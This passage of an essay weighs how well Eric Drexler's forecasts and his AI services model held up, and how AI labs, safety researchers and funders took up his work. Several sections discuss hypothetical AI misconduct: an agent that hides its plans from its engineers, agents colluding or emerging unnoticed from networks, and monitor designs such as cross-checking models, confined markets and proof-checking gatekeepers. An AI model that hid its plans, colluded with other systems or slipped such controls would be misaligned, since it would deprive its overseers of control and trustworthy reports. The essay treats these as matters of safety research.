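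Missed forecasts should also count when a reader's only reason for accepting that something is possible was that the author seemed to have good judgement. Most readers can't check the quantum chemistry behind *Nanosystems*, but they can check whether a forecast came true. If the forecasts are bad, readers who relied on the author's judgement have less reason to trust the chemistry, though the bad forecasts don't affect whether the chemistry is right.

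### Finding a fair comparison

In a 2023 discussion of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), one participant warned that a list of a forecaster's hits and misses means little without a comparison with other people or methods, particularly when it includes a forecast as safe as the continued use of deep learning. Someone replied that a bigger problem was that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score, and that Drexler had not done so.

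Even clear predictions are hard to score. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. According to Open Philanthropy, the researcher Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 passed, with an average rating of 2 or better. Nobody knows whether that is a good result, because no one rated a competing list from the same year.

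On Albright's scale, a believer would rate Drexler's assembler "Not Yet" and a sceptic would rate it "just wrong". Both ratings count as failures, but choosing between them requires an opinion on whether anyone can build the assembler, so the score cannot settle that question.

Other scorers have been stricter or more lenient. *Futurist predictions*, which examines well-known futurists whose predictions are old enough to test, rates only 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's as correct. Its standards differ from Albright's, so the two figures don't show that Kahn and Wiener were six times better. The essay also recommends examining forecasters' methods, because few people who make predictions decades ahead have a track record yet.

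In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky looked at predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose for their fame as writers rather than their accuracy. He found it unclear what to compare a futurist's record with, and he thought the three writers' predictions were much less careful than today's forecasts about AI.

*Futurism's Track Record* describes the pattern most favourable to Drexler. It reports an impression, formed from tracking down many old predictions, that respectable opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists who respect known physics judge feasibility far better, but are often too optimistic about timing. On this account, Drexler's missed dates are ordinary and are weak evidence against his engineering. The essay acknowledges that it rests on impressions rather than a systematic survey, and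 histories of technology probably overrepresent ideas that worked.

The same essay finds that futurists are bad at predicting the social consequences of technology. This is more of a problem for Drexler's AI work, much of which concerns what companies will choose to build and how people will use it. The critic's complaint about the shape of the future is therefore a stronger objection to that work than the complaint about dates. A reader could accept every calculation in *Nanosystems* and still doubt Drexler's predictions about what people would do.

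### Scoring the AI services model

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, the 2023 post that faulted Drexler for leaving out foundation models, also said he had correctly predicted that there would be millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a single entity, and that developers would still be using deep learning.

A commenter argued that Drexler deserved credit for neither point. Nobody he was arguing with had expected deep learning to disappear, and the millions of AIs were copies of a few large models. Every copy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same memories and much the same values, with no factions among them. Drexler had pictured separate services that people would combine like products in an economy, and the commenter said the field had "very much" not gone that way.

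The post's author replied that GPT-4 was the kind of bounded service Drexler had described, since it did not pursue long-term goals or coordinate with its copies. The author added that a general model could lead to specialised work, just as versatile people take specialised jobs. The commenter thought that OpenAI sold a service for business reasons and that companies were already moving towards agents. They discussed betting on the question or revisiting it in two years.

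The dispute about copies matters for safety because Drexler wanted AI systems to check one another's work, and identical checkers may miss the same errors. Another participant had noticed that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking when shown the text in a fresh session, but still preferred a checker from a different developer. The participant added that even this might fail if both models had learned from the same corrupted data.

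The commenter also compared Drexler with Yudkowsky, who in 2017 had sketched a disaster inside one company. Its engineers train a research system they cannot read, correct the misbehaviour they notice, and end up with an agent that hides its plans. The commenter thought this sketch had proved a better guide than CAIS. The post's author sided with Yudkowsky on the unreadable networks, since Drexler had probably exaggerated how transparent a collection of services would be, but called the agent's hidden plans speculation. Neither man had written his scenario as a list of predictions to score, so each side could choose the parts that suited it.

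Another reader thought the post was too gentle. In this reader's view, CAIS depended on people relaxing their supervision only as they came to trust systems they understood. It also depended on the existing economy staying slightly ahead of what general AI could produce, so that investors would have little reason to pay for general AI and a rogue system would have little to exploit.

The part about investors has plainly proved wrong. Companies have spent very large sums on general models, and by late 2026 the leading ones work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The commenter was right about the direction of the industry, though Drexler had also expected people to build agents.

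Drexler's account of how AI would improve has been more accurate. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, with people still involved. This looks more like the gradual automation of AI development he described than like one machine rewriting itself in isolation. It does not clearly show that he was more accurate than Yudkowsky, because the commenter had argued in 2023 that everyone expected this stage and that AI systems would later improve without people.

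The commenter preferred Yudkowsky's forecast but gave Drexler "significant credit" for predicting for many years that a singularity, an upheaval caused by advanced AI, would come in 2026. Drexler had also expected assemblers and revived patients by that year. The pace of AI makes the credit understandable, but there is no agreed test for a singularity, and anyone who counts the 2026 prediction in Drexler's favour should also count his other forecasts for that year.

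The success of AI agents shows that people want them and can build them. It does not refute Drexler's argument that very capable systems can do bounded jobs without long-term goals of their own. That argument would be in doubt if developers seriously tried to build powerful systems for bounded jobs and kept getting systems that pursued goals beyond those jobs.

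## Which audiences took up the AI work

People argued about how to score Drexler's forecasts mostly on a few forums. Other groups have left firmer evidence of how they treated his AI work, because they hired him, heard him speak, cited him or funded the institute where he worked. If the nanotechnology dispute hurt him with some audiences and helped him with others, that evidence should differ between them.

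### Talks at the laboratories

Drexler presented his argument at AI laboratories before he published it. In his 2018 London talk, he said he had given similar talks at OpenAI, DeepMind and FHI, and to rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area, usually to smaller groups with more discussion. He recalled that at DeepMind the previous autumn, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, had remarked on the assumption in disaster scenarios that "we have superintelligence without common sense".

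Drexler used the remark to introduce his proposal that developers train a model on many examples of what people approve and disapprove of. A planning system would describe a possible action to this model, which would predict whether people would object, welcome the result or disagree among themselves. Like his translator, the model would only make predictions and would not plan actions.

The only account of Drexler's talks to people at two leading laboratories is his own, and he did not say who arranged them or whether either laboratory changed anything afterwards. If his account is accurate, the nanotechnology dispute did not stop people there from listening to him.

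People at the laboratories may have heard little from Drexler about nanotechnology. In London, when someone asked whether a state could use AI services to take over the world, he said that AI would greatly expand what people can produce. He expected this to come mainly from "physics-limited production technology", which he described as outside the Overton window. He apparently meant something like atomically precise manufacturing, but used a name that few listeners would connect with grey goo. If he was as discreet at the laboratories, their interest in his AI work is weak evidence of what they thought of his earlier career.

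### Distributed AGI at Google DeepMind

Eight years after the DeepMind talk, researchers at the company cited the 2019 report as a precedent for their work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that most safety methods assume artificial general intelligence will first appear as a single system from a single developer. They consider another possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which many agents with different skills can together do what none of them can do alone.

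Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. Their economic argument, like Drexler's, is that specialists cost less.

Tomašev and colleagues credit Drexler with the claim that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinated services than from one agent. But they draw a more worrying conclusion than he did, fearing that a general intelligence could emerge from a network of agents without anyone noticing. Agents might also collude, and it could be hard to establish who was responsible for any harm. The researchers propose confining agents to controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, with people checking outputs before they affect anything outside.

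The DeepMind researchers take up a question that Drexler left open in his 2019 report, which called for further study of how to stop collections of services from starting to behave like agents. They accept much of his picture of how AI might develop, but not all of his confidence that AI developed this way would be safer.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the report for the narrower point that systems of many agents may emerge from markets in AI services and tools without anyone designing them. It also cites Tomašev's work on agent economies, so the two citations may not be independent. In the passages that cite Drexler, both papers present him as the author of a model of AI and do not mention nanotechnology.

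Tomašev and colleagues also name several other precedents, and they could agree with Drexler about distributed systems while rejecting the rest of his report. But with those other precedents to cite, they could easily have left him out if they had thought his name would embarrass them.

### Open agencies and Safeguarded AI

AI safety researchers have also used Drexler's ideas in new designs. In early 2023 Drexler proposed what he called open agencies. He had noticed that language models can produce many different answers on request, and that people discard most of them. In an open agency, some models would propose plans and others would criticise and compare them. Agents with budgets and deadlines would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitored the results.

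The proposal addresses one complaint about Comprehensive AI Services, that a narrow service cannot do difficult work. Drexler divided the work into roles, and a single, very capable model could fill any or all of them. He thought this suited long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, but accepted that a single agent may be better for driving a car.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as "davidad", had published a related design, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, about two months earlier. It separates learning about the world from planning and from acting. Some AI services would help people write a mathematical model of the world, and others would help them state what they want. Software would then try to prove that a plan stays within the agreed limits before anyone puts it into action.

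Dalrymple also wrote that he found Drexler's arguments about collusion convincing, which is better evidence of influence than a citation in a list. In a chapter of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that people can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. Dalrymple accepted this but thought it would take careful design and a large number of systems. He agreed with Yudkowsky that when only two systems play against each other, collusion becomes close to certain as they grow more intelligent.

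*Open Agency Architecture*, a forum page, lists both Drexler and Dalrymple among the people behind the proposal. Dalrymple's draft appeared before Drexler's post, so the published texts do not show who influenced whom, and the two men may have developed the idea in conversation.

Dalrymple then took his design to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" for AI systems that run infrastructure such as electricity grids. AI would help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, and people would audit it. Another AI would look for a proof that the AI running the grid stays within an agreed level of risk under every starting condition the model allows. For instance, the chance that it harms someone who would otherwise have been safe might have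 to be below 1 in 10,000. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

None of the document's 58 references is to Drexler. An ordinary explanation is that most of them concern mathematics, machine learning and methods of proof, and the one argument for which Dalrymple had credited Drexler, about collusion, has no real place in the document. A civil servant might well also prefer to leave out a name that readers associate with grey goo. The references are not all academic, as one is to a post on an AI safety forum. In a note added to his own forum draft in March 2024, Dalrymple still called Safeguarded AI "an open agency architecture", so forum readers could see a connection to Drexler that was not visible in the government document.

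According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has taken over from Dalrymple as director, and the programme will focus more on applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

Other safety researchers treat Drexler's model as one of the main alternatives. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, reviews the model in its discussion of whether advanced AI will consist of power-seeking agents, then covers pressures that might produce such agents anyway.

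Some readers remain unconvinced. One objection, circulated under the name of Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, is that dividing a system into services either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves one part so intelligent that the whole problem of controlling it returns. Drexler replied that he had never assumed any limit on the intelligence of the parts. In another comment, preserved on the forum page *Eric Drexler*, he said that interest in open agencies was growing and that the worst of "the era of unitary-agent social proof" was over. He meant that researchers had assumed AI would be a single agent partly because their colleagues did. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but in that comment he blamed his slow progress with this audience on this assumption and did not mention nanotechnology.

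### Research posts

At FHI, Drexler worked across the hall from Nick Bostrom, whose theory he was disputing. The institute published his report with a notice that the views were his own. Oxford placed him in its philosophy faculty, and he told the London audience he had been surprised to find "philosophy" on his business card.

Since then, policy institutes have been his main employers and hosts. On his newsletter, Drexler says that he works on the geopolitical implications of advanced AI at RAND Europe and advises GovAI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. Forethought's page, *Eric Drexler*, lists him as a research affiliate. GovAI's page, *Eric Drexler*, also calls him an affiliate but lists no publications by him.

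The post at RAND Europe is stronger evidence of confidence in Drexler than an affiliation, which usually commits an institute to little. RAND Europe works on many subjects unrelated to AI, and a reputation for unsound technical claims could have counted against him there. GovAI, by contrast, grew out of FHI, where people already knew him. They may have chosen him because they liked him, or because they had worked with him and could judge his ability themselves. In either case, they had less need to rely on what chemists had said about him in 2003.

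### Open Philanthropy

The funder Open Philanthropy used Drexler as a source on nanotechnology and supported an institute where he was a researcher. Nick Beckstead, Drexler's former colleague at FHI, had a large part in both.

Beckstead and his colleagues interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Marblestone, and the sceptics Jones and Moriarty for Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation of atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy reported that scientists had reached no consensus on whether the technology was feasible, and said that its staff had not carefully considered the merits of the arguments. It focused "substantially" on Drexler's perspective because few people had worked on the subject and he had done much of the work. It also disclosed that Beckstead, who prepared the investigation, had worked with Drexler.

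Drexler had the most influence over the terms of the investigation. Open Philanthropy studied factories rather than assemblers, partly because Drexler said the evidence for factories was stronger, and this choice left it unclear how much of the best-known criticism still applied. In conversations that have no public notes, Drexler also told the staff that Jones, Smalley and the Royal Society had misunderstood him. The distinction between factories and assemblers is real, but Open Philanthropy let an interested party help decide which of his critics were relevant.

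Open Philanthropy did not take Drexler's side on the disputed questions. Drexler and Phoenix thought that with substantial investment and an agreed approach, people might develop a dangerous or world-changing form of the technology within a decade. The other three expected it to take longer. Open Philanthropy reported both opinions and remained uncertain whether faster progress would even be desirable.

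Beckstead consulted Drexler and Marblestone again in September 2016. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes a workshop they had helped organise on a molecular 3D printer, a device that would move building blocks of a few hundred atoms into place according to outside instructions. Drexler estimated that a prototype would take three to six research groups three to five years at $10–20 million a year, or $30–100 million in all. Marblestone estimated about $50 million.

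The US Department of Energy helped pay for the workshop, the second it had supported on atomically precise manufacturing. So at least one federal agency was willing to back the subject, though on a tiny scale, ten years after the National Research Council had asked for experiments. Drexler acknowledged that he knew of no promising way to reach his goal with scanning probes, the method Moriarty had favoured, because individual reactions were difficult and unreliable and a single mistake could ruin the product.

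Beckstead also investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its general support for the institute partly by Beckstead's high opinion of Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* Beckstead considered FHI's most significant output. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) records further awards of up to £13.4 million over three years, made about six months before FHI published Drexler's report. These grants show confidence in the institute as a whole but are weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of Drexler's AI work. Drexler's funding seems to have come through the institutions that employed him, not grants in his own name.

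The people in this network trusted Drexler to explain his ideas and regarded him as a leading expert on them, but this did not lead them to believe his conclusions. Such trust would make readers more willing to consider a long, unfamiliar report on AI. The separate signs of confidence in him are weaker evidence than they appear, because Beckstead took part in the 2015 investigation, the 2016 conversation and both decisions about FHI.

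### Mainstream machine learning and scholars of technology

There is much less evidence from outside this network. The DeepMind paper comes closest to showing that Drexler has mainstream readers in machine learning, though it too is about safety. Many engineers now build teams of agents with separate jobs, as he recommended, but Tomašev and colleagues say developers do this mainly to improve performance and handle larger problems. Engineers could have discovered those advantages without reading Drexler. An engineer who had never heard of Smalley might still ignore the 2019 report because it contains no new training method.

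Academics who study technology had more reason to remember the nanotechnology dispute, and Miles Brundage said in 2014 that they treated it as a warning. It is unclear how they responded to Drexler's AI report five years later. They were already neglecting molecular manufacturing before then, and the same preference for nearer-term problems may have led them to pass over his work on AI.

An unknown author would have reached these scholars without Drexler's reputation, but might never have had an office at FHI or a chance to speak at DeepMind.
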